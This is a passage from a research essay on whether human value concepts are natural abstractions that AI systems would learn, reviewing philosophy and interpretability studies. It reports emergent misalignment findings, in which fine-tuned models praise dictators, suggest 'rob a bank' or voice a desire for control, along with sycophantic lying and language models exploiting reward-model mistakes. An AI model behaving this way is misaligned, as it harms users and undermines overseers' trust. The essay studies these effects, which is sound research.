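If Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts, all the evidence about gears, birds and electrons could be sound and still reveal little about happiness. Several replies tried to close the gap:

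- Predicting people requires a model of what they want. Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher, compared this to predicting the mistakes of mathematics students, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. He expected an AI to model even the values that people profess and don't act on, because people use them to model themselves. Another commenter objected that neither the professed values nor the ones people would endorse on reflection form a coherent whole that extends to very unfamiliar circumstances.
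- David Jilk argued that an AI with completely alien concepts couldn't use human science either. It would be unable to read the textbooks and would have to repeat centuries of slow experiments, during which people could switch it off. This makes a mind that is both wholly alien and immediately dangerous less likely, although the system that models everything as quantum fields would escape the argument.
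- *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that current AI systems have to learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean very early on. The essay accepts that a system can know this without caring about it, but thinks that early knowledge makes it likelier for such concepts to shape the system's motivations. Natural selection had no such option, since early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for it to use.

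Wentworth returned to the question about a year and a half later and agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do. But he suggested that "easy *for a human* to understand" might still be a natural concept for any system that predicts humans, and that designers could use it as long as they didn't expect the system to care about it. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement considerably. It also means that a reflective concept is natural only as part of a model of people, so whether it holds up in unfamiliar situations depends on how well that model works there.

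### Two arguments from philosophy

In 1981, the philosopher John McDowell suggested that evaluative concepts may be *shapeless*. A slap, a joke and a refusal to speak can all be cruel, yet they may share no feature that can be described without using evaluative words. If so, someone who didn't share the point of view behind the word "cruel" couldn't predict how people would apply it to new cases, however many examples they had seen.

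Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn such words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in similar ways, which they couldn't do if the examples had no pattern. This is a persuasive argument that a pattern exists, but the pattern may lie in how people react to the acts rather than in the acts themselves. McDowell's outsider would then have much the same problem as Yudkowsky's AI. A learner that studied only the slap, the joke and the silence would miss the pattern, but one that also modelled the people involved could find it.

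The other argument concerns what moral words refer to. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. When people there say "water", they are talking about that other liquid, so they aren't disagreeing with us about water. In 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a *Moral Twin Earth*, where people's use of "right" is governed by whether actions respect certain duties, while on Earth it is governed by the consequences of actions. If "right" worked like "water", the two groups would be talking about different things. But most readers feel that the two groups would be disagreeing about what is right, so the property that causes people to use a moral word apparently doesn't settle what the word means.

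One reply appeals to *reference magnetism*, an idea that David Lewis developed in the 1980s. Some properties are more natural than others, and a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use reasonably well. Mark van Roojen and others have applied this to morality. If one especially natural property lies near both groups' use of "right", both groups are referring to it, and at least one of them is partly wrong about it.

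This would be very good news for alignment, because an AI that used the word at all competently would be referring to the same property. But the reply works only if such a property exists, which is the natural abstraction hypothesis applied to the hardest case. The disagreement also has a simpler explanation. The two groups may share inputs such as harm, promises and cooperation, but weigh them differently when deciding what to do. They would then have enough in common to argue, as the two people who compared liberty with safety did, even if no single set of weights were right.

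### Where the case for a common cause is strong

The concepts differ mainly in what keeps their features together and whether it would still do so in unfamiliar conditions. The ranking below is a judgement based on these arguments, not a measurement.

| Concept | Case for a common cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Strong | Shared growth processes keep the features together, although unrelated plants can also grow as trees |
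| Human being | Strong | Common descent, with no surviving close relatives to blur the edge. Embryos are still disputed |
| Pain | Fairly strong in animals | Nerves and brain link injury, distress and avoidance. A digital mind might show only some of these |
| Happiness | Moderate | Brain processes link mood, behaviour and reports, but people also use the word for satisfaction with a whole life |
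| Person | Moderate | In adults, one brain supports memory, feeling and choice. Other minds could have any one without the rest |
| Justice | Moderate to weak | All groups face problems of cooperation, but human instincts and culture supply much of the detail |
| Gender | Mixed | Biological development links many bodily features, while law and custom link others |
| Harm | Weak as a single concept | A broken leg, a theft and an insult have different causes and are alike mainly in making someone worse off |
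| Honour | Weak today | The institutions that once kept its features together have mostly gone |
| Human values as a whole | Weak | People share many instincts, but cultures and individuals weigh them differently |

Legal equality doesn't fit easily into the table. Courts and legislatures deliberately keep its features together, and they can repair the concept when a new case threatens to break it, as they did when they extended the vote to women. An infection causes the symptoms of an illness to occur together, but it doesn't repair the concept of that illness. Legal equality may therefore last as long as the institutions do, but an AI that gained control over the courts could change what it required.

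Harm is the most awkward of these concepts for AI designers, who rely on it heavily. Bodily injury may be nearly as clear a concept as pain, but harm in general depends on what makes a life go better or worse, so it is subject to all the uncertainty about happiness and much of the disagreement about weights. An instruction to avoid breaking people's legs is far less likely to splinter than an instruction to avoid harming them, but it leaves out nearly everything the second was meant to cover.

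## Value concepts inside language models

Companies train language models to avoid harm, so these models already have to apply a concept that may have no single cause behind it. Researchers can read a model's internal activity while it answers and change that activity to see the effect. They have used both methods to study truthfulness since at least 2023, and have also used them to study harm and bad conduct.

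The results bear on three questions. *Representation* is whether the model's internal activity distinguishes cases of a concept from other cases. *Stability*, as before, is whether that distinction still works on unfamiliar cases. *Use* is whether the distinction affects what the model does. A model could represent dishonesty, recognise it in every new situation and lie anyway. Or it could pass every test of honesty by tracking some other feature that had always coincided with honesty.

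### From insecure code to crime

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a little further training, called *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The resulting model also praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

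Models fine-tuned on the same faulty code, but with a harmless reason for it, such as a course on computer security, showed little of the broad misalignment.

Writing code with security holes and praising dictators involve hardly any of the same words or skills. If the model represented them separately, training on one should barely affect the other. If it represents both as bad conduct, the easiest way to fit the new examples may be to increase bad conduct in general. The security-course version supports this second explanation, because the code was nearly identical and only its apparent purpose had changed. A shared representation would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, since nobody had set out to teach the model that these things belong together.

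Strictly, though, Betley and colleagues observed only what the models did. Their result concerns use, and the broad concept is an inference from it.

The behaviour is fairly easy to reproduce. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included "rob a bank". The effect also appeared when they trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A numerical reward contains far less information than 6,000 written examples, so they suspect that the training drew on something already in the model.

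In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with two OpenAI models and two Qwen models. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better conduct.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
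| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The Qwen models also got somewhat worse after training on secure code, so part of their decline may come from the fine-tuning itself.

The security-course comparison has been harder to reproduce. Nadaf tried it on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and found misaligned answers in 1.8–5.2% of cases after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original pattern. A more sensitive measurement slightly favoured the original account, because the first step of training on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the first step on the educational version did. But much of the argument that the model responds to intentions depends on this comparison, so its failure in a smaller model matters.

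Measurement is a problem throughout this research. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the usual single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in conduct. Models with similar rates can also misbehave in different ways, as Wang and colleagues had already found. Their models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated people's privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. One broad concept of bad conduct would not by itself predict these differences.

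### Is there a single direction for bad conduct?

To test for representation, researchers record a fine-tuned model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it gives misaligned answers and while it gives aligned ones. They average the activity for each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other, which gives a *direction* that separates the two kinds. They can then compare the directions from different fine-tunes by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

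In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the directions linked to misalignment in models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. The similarities were mostly above 0.8, and removing the direction found in one model reduced misalignment in others. This is evidence that the models both represent misalignment and use that representation. It also suggests that the representation is somewhat stable, because a direction found with bad advice on one subject worked on another.

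Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, which move information between words, by how much each contributed to the misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine questions.

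All three fine-tunes also started from the same model and learned from similar-looking advice. They would probably share heads even if a separately trained model had organised the same behaviour differently, so the result is only weak evidence that different learners converge.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied more than advice. They extracted directions from fine-tuned versions of two other models, Olmo and Qwen, each with 32 billion parameters.

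| Fine-tunes compared | Model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |

The similarity almost disappears when one of the datasets consists of insecure code, the kind of data that started this line of research. Removing the wrong direction can also make misalignment worse. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

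The row for unpopular tastes may be the hardest to reconcile with a concept of moral wrongness. In that dataset, the assistant expresses harmless preferences, such as a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. Yet the direction for unpopular tastes is about as close to the direction for bad medical advice as the direction for financial advice is. Whatever these fine-tunes share seems not to match bad conduct, since it includes odd tastes but leaves out insecure code.

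This means the published direction can't be treated as a general switch for misalignment. The subtraction method could still have missed a broad concept, because an average difference between answers also picks up their style and format.

### Villains in the training text

The leading rival explanation is that the model has learned a type of character. Human text includes many villains, cynics and con artists, and a model has to learn how they talk in order to predict it. Fine-tuning on bad advice may then make the model more likely to answer as such a character, who would also praise dictators.

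Wang and colleagues found features that fit this account. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested the effect of turning each one up or down. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others were most active on sarcasm. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" before giving a bad answer.

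In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar components in four open models. Turning up a single component produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Which explanation is right matters for whether human values rest on natural abstractions. A moral concept groups actions by what is wrong with them, whereas a character type groups them by who would do them. A fictional character who writes a malicious program may well admire tyrants too, because the writer wanted a villain, but plenty of real people write insecure code through carelessness, and some fraudsters are kind to their families. If the features of "bad conduct" occur together in a model mainly because writers put them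 together, there is no particular reason for the cluster to extend sensibly to actions that no story has covered. The character explanation also makes better sense of the unpopular tastes, since a contrary character might have them.

Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before any misaligned fine-tuning. He gave the unmodified 14-billion-parameter model each answer in a set twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions describing the same speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical both times, the difference in the model's activity reflected how the speaker was described. The main differences in four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

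When Nadaf blocked this part of the activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, which is good evidence that the model uses it. The drop to zero is weaker evidence, because blocking the activity also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, giving bad advice, so the drop shows little about why bad advice spreads.

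### Other accounts of the same behaviour

Li and colleagues reject the explanation that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character. Using the original model's internal activity, they measured how close each of 822 questions was to the fine-tuning data, and found that misalignment was strongest on the closest questions. The average correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped questions in batches of up to 20 and used the layer with the best result, so distance would probably predict single answers less well. When they instructed four models to act evil, the average correlation was about −0.08.

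The evidence counts against a complete switch, but it is compatible with a character that the model adopts more readily in conversations like those it trained on. Li and colleagues also found that bad content in the form of code produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the same content in the form of advice. A concept of bad conduct that depended only on meaning should have been less sensitive to format.

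*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning undoes the model's existing alignment. If so, a model could become misaligned without a general concept of badness, because fine-tuning would only remove the earlier suppression of bad answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. In their reinforcement learning experiments, however, models without safety training became considerably more misaligned than models with it, which suggests that such training gives some protection.

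Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters. They had models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, while playing each of 100 people. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and for 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tuning on secure code raised the share to 48%, which is more than half of the same increase. GPT-4o's answers to a personality questionnaire became more extreme after fine-tuning on insecure code but not on secure code. If they are right, fine-tuning can make a model's moral distinctions cruder as well as worsen its behavior.

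It is also unclear how durable these changes are. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from their insecure-code model by training it on only 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly rapid recovery, but traces most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers removed these differences, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The researchers found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

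Another result from Wang and colleagues shows why representation and use need separate tests. They mixed bad examples into good ones in different proportions. With 5% bad examples, the component for questionable characters was already clearly more active, but the model gave no misaligned answers in the evaluation, so testing only the answers would have missed the change. Misaligned behavior appeared only when the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

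### Reading truth and wrongness off a model

A more direct way to test whether a model represents a concept is to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results. If the total reliably separates true statements from false ones, the activity contains information about truth. Researchers test whether the representation is stable by applying the probe, with its weights unchanged, to a new topic or format. Neither test shows that the model uses the information, because a model can carry information that has no effect on its answers.

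Most of the scores below are AUROCs, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and near 0 means the probe nearly always ranks the false statement higher.

Probes often work very well on new topics. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to detect lies about geography in a small Qwen model, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. The paper warns that the probe may have detected some feature of sentence structure instead of deception, and leaves tests on other formats for later. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical truth largely kept working across writing styles and branches of medicine, but were less reliable, and sometimes failed, on a different collection of medical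 questions.

How well a truth probe transfers can depend as much on the model's instructions as on the topic. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts, while a probe trained on another kind transferred poorly. When the researchers told the model to judge whether each statement was true, the two probes scored 1.0 and 0.96. Transfer to harder tasks remained poor even with instructions.

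A small change in wording can reveal that a probe has learned the wrong feature. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and tested them on "x is smaller than y". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with a classifier that uses only the words. This classifier gets every new statement wrong, because the pairs of numbers that made the old statements true make the new ones false. The probe on a model with 13 billion parameters was right only 7% of the time. It had apparently learned something close to "the first number is bigger", which matched the truth in all its training examples. The probe on a model with 70 billion parameters was more general, but it was right only 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

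### Honesty comes apart

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which used five sets of statements to study Llama-3.3-70B. In four of the sets, a statement's truth depended on definitions, facts about the world, logic or a work of fiction. The fifth contained statements about conduct, such as "I told the jury the correct information", which counted as true if most people would consider the conduct ethical. A probe trained on any one set worked well on the other four.

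Of these results, this one comes closest to a stable concept of moral wrongness, but the probe may track something like normality or acceptability instead of truth or moral rightness. It works on both "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", which states a fact, and "I told the jury the correct information", which describes an action. Both are acceptable things to say. The ethical statements also described conduct on which people mostly agree, so they couldn't show how the probe would handle a disputed or unfamiliar case.

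Ying and colleagues then tested two kinds of lying in which the usual features of honesty no longer occur together. To test sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user had claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to agree with the user. In the other test, the user told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so the researchers counted true ones as lies.

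The probes from the five sets scored only about 0.55 on these two tests. In the pretending test, a probe for literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one for doing what the user expects close to 1, so the probes evidently tracked neither consistently. In ordinary conversation, an honest answer is true, matches what the speaker believes and is what the listener wants. These are the features of a concept in Armstrong's sense, and the two tests, like furred rubes, are cases where the usual features don't all occur together.

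A probe trained on all the kinds of lying together did well on each, so Ying and colleagues argue that a general direction for truth exists alongside narrower ones. That is a fair conclusion about representation, but the result is weaker evidence that the concept is stable in new situations. They could find the general direction only with labelled examples of each kind of lying, and they warn that new kinds of deception may still escape a broadly trained probe.

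Part of the separation came from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the four non-ethical sets scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before that training and 0.62 after it. The cases were the same both times, so the drop came from a change in how the model represented them.

The general direction also failed to steer a model towards correct answers. Ying and colleagues added different directions to the activity of a smaller Llama model as it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most of the narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, while the general one slightly reduced it. So the direction that best detects falsehood across subjects may have no useful influence on whether the model tells the truth. However, the questions were all factual, and the general direction might have done better on a test of sycophancy.

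### When a probe carries over

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, offer a theory of why some probes transfer and others don't. Suppose someone trains a probe to separate harmful from harmless statements about medicine and then applies it to finance. In each subject, the step from the average harmless statement to the average harmful one has some direction in the model's activity. Let α be the cosine similarity of the two directions, d the distance between the averages in finance, and σ the spread of the probe's scores there. The share of errors in finance is then approximately

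Φ(−(d / 2σ) × α)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is 4σ, the error rates are as follows.

| Similarity of the two directions (α) | Errors in the new subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 84.1% |

The formula assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed and that someone has reset the probe's threshold to halfway between the two averages in the new subject.

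Ying and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with this. The similarity between two probes' directions, weighted by how much the test data vary along each dimension, accounted for 98% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's cases, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for only 56%. But calculating either similarity requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new setting. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a probe succeeded or failed than at predicting whether it will, which limits its value for cases that nobody knows how to label.

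Yang and colleagues also worked out what α becomes by the end of training in a simple network without nonlinear steps. Let ν measure how much the data depend on a particular combination of concept and context, relative to how much they depend on the concept alone. There is one such ratio for the inputs (ν_x) and another for the outputs that the network learns to produce (ν_y). Then

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

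If both ratios are 0.25, α is 0.6. If either is zero, α is 1 and the concept has the same direction in both contexts. In networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear step, the inputs matter more, and clean outputs don't guarantee an α of 1.

This gives a little mathematical support to Wentworth's expectation that the structure of the world shapes a learner's concepts, although in the simple network the training goal matters equally. The result is less encouraging for the concept of harm, which depends heavily on combinations of act and context. For example, cutting someone with a knife is harmful in the street but helpful in an operating theatre. If the theory extends to such concepts, their directions should line up less well across contexts than those of shape or colour.

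Part of the theory was tested on Gemma 4, a Google language model, using 18 concepts defined by pairs of words in two languages, such as "man" and "hombre". Removing one nonlinear step just before the measurement made the directions more similar for all 18 concepts and improved the probes' accuracy by about one percentage point on average. Each concept was the change of language itself, so the result doesn't show whether a probe that detects harm in English would also work in Spanish.

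### Do models from different developers agree?

If value-relevant concepts converge, models from different companies should make similar moral judgements. Costa and Vicente's questionnaire provides some evidence that they do. Before any extra fine-tuning, the average KL divergence between the answers of the two OpenAI models and the two Qwen models was only 0.19 bits, or about 0.25 bits excluding each model's comparison with itself, which is always zero. Fine-tuning on insecure code moved the models much further, to an average of 2.03 bits from the originals.

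However, these distributions combine the answers to all 30 items. Suppose one model gives 5 to every fairness item and 0 to every loyalty item, while another does the reverse. If there are as many fairness items as loyalty items, the combined distributions will be identical even though the models disagree on every item. The models were also playing 100 assigned characters, so similar answers may show that they share an idea of how such people talk.

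Li and colleagues ran a better test by comparing judgements of the same answers. GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 1,000 answers from 0 to 100 for how harmful, deceptive, evil or misaligned they were. The average rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.60. GPT-5.4's correlation with the researchers' own ratings of 200 answers was also 0.60. Models from different companies therefore agreed with one another about as well as GPT-5.4 agreed with the researchers, though far from perfectly.

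Some of the disagreement may be noise, since Nadaf found that a judge model of this kind uses only about ten different scores. Some may arise because one score had to cover four concepts, so a model that gives more weight to deception will rank a polite lie differently from one that gives more weight to injury. As with liberty and safety, models could share all four concepts and still weigh them differently. These scores measure how models judge when prompted, which is evidence about representation but doesn't show whether each model would act on its own verdict.

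### Reward models and unusual answers

Disagreement has more serious consequences when developers use the judge's scores to train another model. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. That training pushes the language model towards answers unlike the ones people compared, so the reward model has to extend its concept of a good answer to new cases.

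In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data from different random starting points. The reward models did about equally well on ordinary test answers, but could give very different scores to answers from a language model trained to maximize the score from one of them. The language model could raise its score from one reward model without improving by the standards of another. The same underspecification appears in image classifiers, but here the training data leaves unspecified what people want.

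Combining several reward models helped, especially when they differed from the start of their training on text and not only in the final stage. It didn't solve the problem, because all the reward models made similar mistakes on some unusual answers, and the language model learned to exploit those mistakes.

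## Tests that would tell the two hypotheses apart

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposed an experiment for each of the three claims in his hypothesis. To test abstractability, researchers would run a detailed, realistic simulation and check whether the information that matters at a distance fits into a small summary. To test human-compatibility, they would check whether people recognise the contents of that summary. To test convergence, they would train a predictor or an agent in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside it. The experiments would need an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any system and present them in a standard form. The final test would be to apply this algorithm to the real world and check whether it returned things like trees and cars.

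Wentworth gave himself six months. An early trial used a randomly wired network of linear relationships, in which two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information. That supported abstractability, but it didn't test human-compatibility because nobody has everyday concepts for parts of a random network. The linear method then failed on chaotic systems because it looks only at a small neighbourhood of a system's possible states, and chaos shows only in long paths that leave the neighbourhood and later return. Wentworth still wrote in September 2021 that he felt "very close" to a program that could take in a simulation and return its abstractions.

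Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that there had been no major experiment almost two years after the announcement, although experiments were the original reason for developing the theory. They thought researchers who study the insides of trained networks were already making progress on convergence. Wentworth replied that he ran experiments when he expected to learn from them, not to persuade others, and that he had done some simple checks on small networks that read handwritten digits. He also said it was hard to know what an experiment measures when it tests the details he was still working out. That is a reasonable way to do research, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging the theory.

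Most of the progress since then has been theoretical. According to the 2024 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth's yearly progress report, he and Lorell spent three to four months building an image editor to let users change the natural latents inside an image generator, for example to move one person's head. The editor "did not work very well", and they got so little useful feedback that they consider the project a major mistake. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. In the 2025 edition, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and says they are still looking for the next one.

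The thermometer therefore doesn't exist yet, and on its own it would measure convergence rather than stability. A reviewer of the 2021 plan also asked what result would count as a failure, which the plan doesn't specify. Researchers could run the four tests below without the thermometer.

### Do the models split into camps?

Suppose researchers train 20 models to judge whether someone is happy, using ordinary cases in which mood, behaviour, memory and self-reports are consistent. The models should differ in architecture and early training, since otherwise they might agree only because they are similar. The researchers then give the models 100 cases at each of several levels of strangeness, from people with slight memory loss to the one-minute programs. They should rank the cases by how rare each combination of features was in training, because ranking them by how much the models disagree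 would guarantee that the models disagree more on stranger cases.

If happiness is a natural abstraction, the models have roughly the same concept, and their mistakes on strange cases should follow no pattern. If the concept splinters, some models will judge happiness by self-reports and others by memory, so two models that disagree about one strange case will probably disagree about the next. The numbers below, invented to illustrate the difference, give the percentage of cases on which two models agree.

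| Strangeness of the cases | Average over all pairs, in both scenarios | Scattered mistakes: any pair | Two camps: same camp | Two camps: opposite camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Mild | 82 | 82 | 96 | 69 |
| Strong | 68 | 68 | 96 | 43 |
| Extreme | 58 | 58 | 96 | 24 |

Average agreement falls the same way in both scenarios, so researchers have to look at individual pairs of models to tell them apart. If the mistakes are scattered, agreement of 68% means that each model is wrong about 20% of the time, and a majority vote of the 20 models is still right in more than 99% of cases. If there are two camps of ten, the vote is usually close to a tie whenever the camps disagree. More training on ordinary cases should reduce scattered mistakes but leave the camps in place, because both camps already judge ordinary cases correctly.

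Near-unanimous agreement would be harder to interpret. All 20 models might have the human concept, or they might all have learned the same simple substitute for it, like the classifiers that read the digit and ignored the photograph. The models might also disagree without forming clear camps, because each weighs the features slightly differently. Researchers could detect this by dividing the 100 cases in half. Two models that disagree unusually often on one half should also do so on the other if they follow different rules, but not if their mistakes are random.

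Two clear camps would be strong evidence that happiness splinters, but they wouldn't entirely refute Wentworth. Each camp might have found a different natural abstraction, as when what seemed to be one illness turns out to be two infections.

### Learners without a shared human source

Today's networks may agree only because they learn from shared human data. Researchers can't remove that human influence entirely, as *An Ontology of Representations* points out, but they can reduce it.

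In one test, researchers would leave instruments running at two sites without choosing what to record. At the first site, one learner gets infrared images and sound, and injured animals cry out. At the second, another learner gets radar and ground vibrations, and injured animals stay silent. Researchers then set up both sets of instruments at a third site and check whether each learner's internal variables predict the other's.

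Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that both learners will have a variable for injury, because bodily damage explains why an animal slows down, protects a limb and avoids what hurt it. The first learner should also recognise an injured animal that makes no sound, treating the cry as a sign of injury that happens to be missing. Armstrong's account makes no firm prediction about whether the learners converge. But if the first learner represents injury only as a bundle of features, the silent animal should be an ambiguous case, like a rube with fur, and different copies of that learner should classify it differently.

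A match would be impressive, though a sceptic could still attribute it to the learners' similar architectures. A failure to match would be more ambiguous, since radar might miss what matters or one learner might have memorised its data. A commenter on *An Ontology of Representations* reported that a system with 97% training accuracy had memorised its texts and could transfer nothing to new ones. Trained on a collection too large to memorise, the same architecture reached only about 43% but learned concepts that worked on novels it had never seen. This result is informal, but it suggests that researchers should check for memorisation before concluding that two learners have different concepts.

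This method works best for concepts like injury and pain. A learner can't discover honour without observing people, and a sensor in a city street records an environment that people designed.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

A language model trained only on old text can be asked about cases that writers of the time never considered, but to which later generations have extended some moral concepts. Asking a modern model to imitate a writer of the period isn't good enough. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a modern model examples of period prose to follow, but its imitations were not consistent with the style of the time. Fine-tuning improved the imitations enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from authentic text.

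Several teams have trained models from scratch on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe their model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*, which also lists most of the others below. *GPT-1905* is the model page for the version of GPT-1900 with a slightly later cut-off.

| Model | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London, 1800–1875 | Up to 1.2 billion |
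| Mr. Chatterbox | Victorian Britain, 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion |
| GPT-1900 and GPT-1905 | English before 1900 and before 1905 | 3.3 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Several cut-offs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion |
| Talkie | English before 1931 | 13 billion |

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds models trained on Polish text from before 1918, which would show whether a result depends on English. *ProgressGym* (2024) provides historical texts labelled with their year of creation, so researchers could choose other cut-off dates.

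The test has to use cases that nobody had settled in print. Votes for women would be a poor choice for TypewriterLM, because New Zealand introduced them in 1893 and the model could repeat existing arguments without extending a concept to a new case. A better question for Talkie would be whether equality before the law requires public buildings to have wheelchair ramps. Researchers would explain the facts in period language, ask the question in many ways, and compare the answers with what people later decided.

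If equality is a natural abstraction, models trained on different archives should mostly extend it in the same direction, and later people should have done so too. If it splinters, the answers should depend on the wording or differ consistently between models. For honour, the researchers could ask about an employee who exposes a fraud and loses his position, a question later people answered by separating courage and honesty from reputation. If a model's verdict on the employee's honour changes with the feature mentioned first, that would support Armstrong's claim that the concept was ready to splinter. A verdict that stays the same would count against it.

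Either result could have another explanation. A model might give the modern answer because modern information has leaked into it. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly names who was US president in 1936, despite its 1930 cut-off. They also warn that training a model to follow instructions can introduce modern attitudes. To avoid this in TypewriterLM, they built the answers for that training from words in pre-1913 documents, plus a short list of function words. They check for leakage by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of 2,344 historical events, which should fall for events after the cut-off. Researchers would need a similar check for moral vocabulary.

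A model might also give the old answer because it is predicting what a writer in 1910 would have said rather than working out what equality implies, or because it isn't capable enough to follow the question. TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for a modern model about half its size. Talkie has a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of training computation, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, so comparing the two would help rule out a lack of ability. But the twin was trained on different kinds of text as well as later text. The Ranke-4B models may offer a cleaner comparison, since one team trained them with several cut-off dates.

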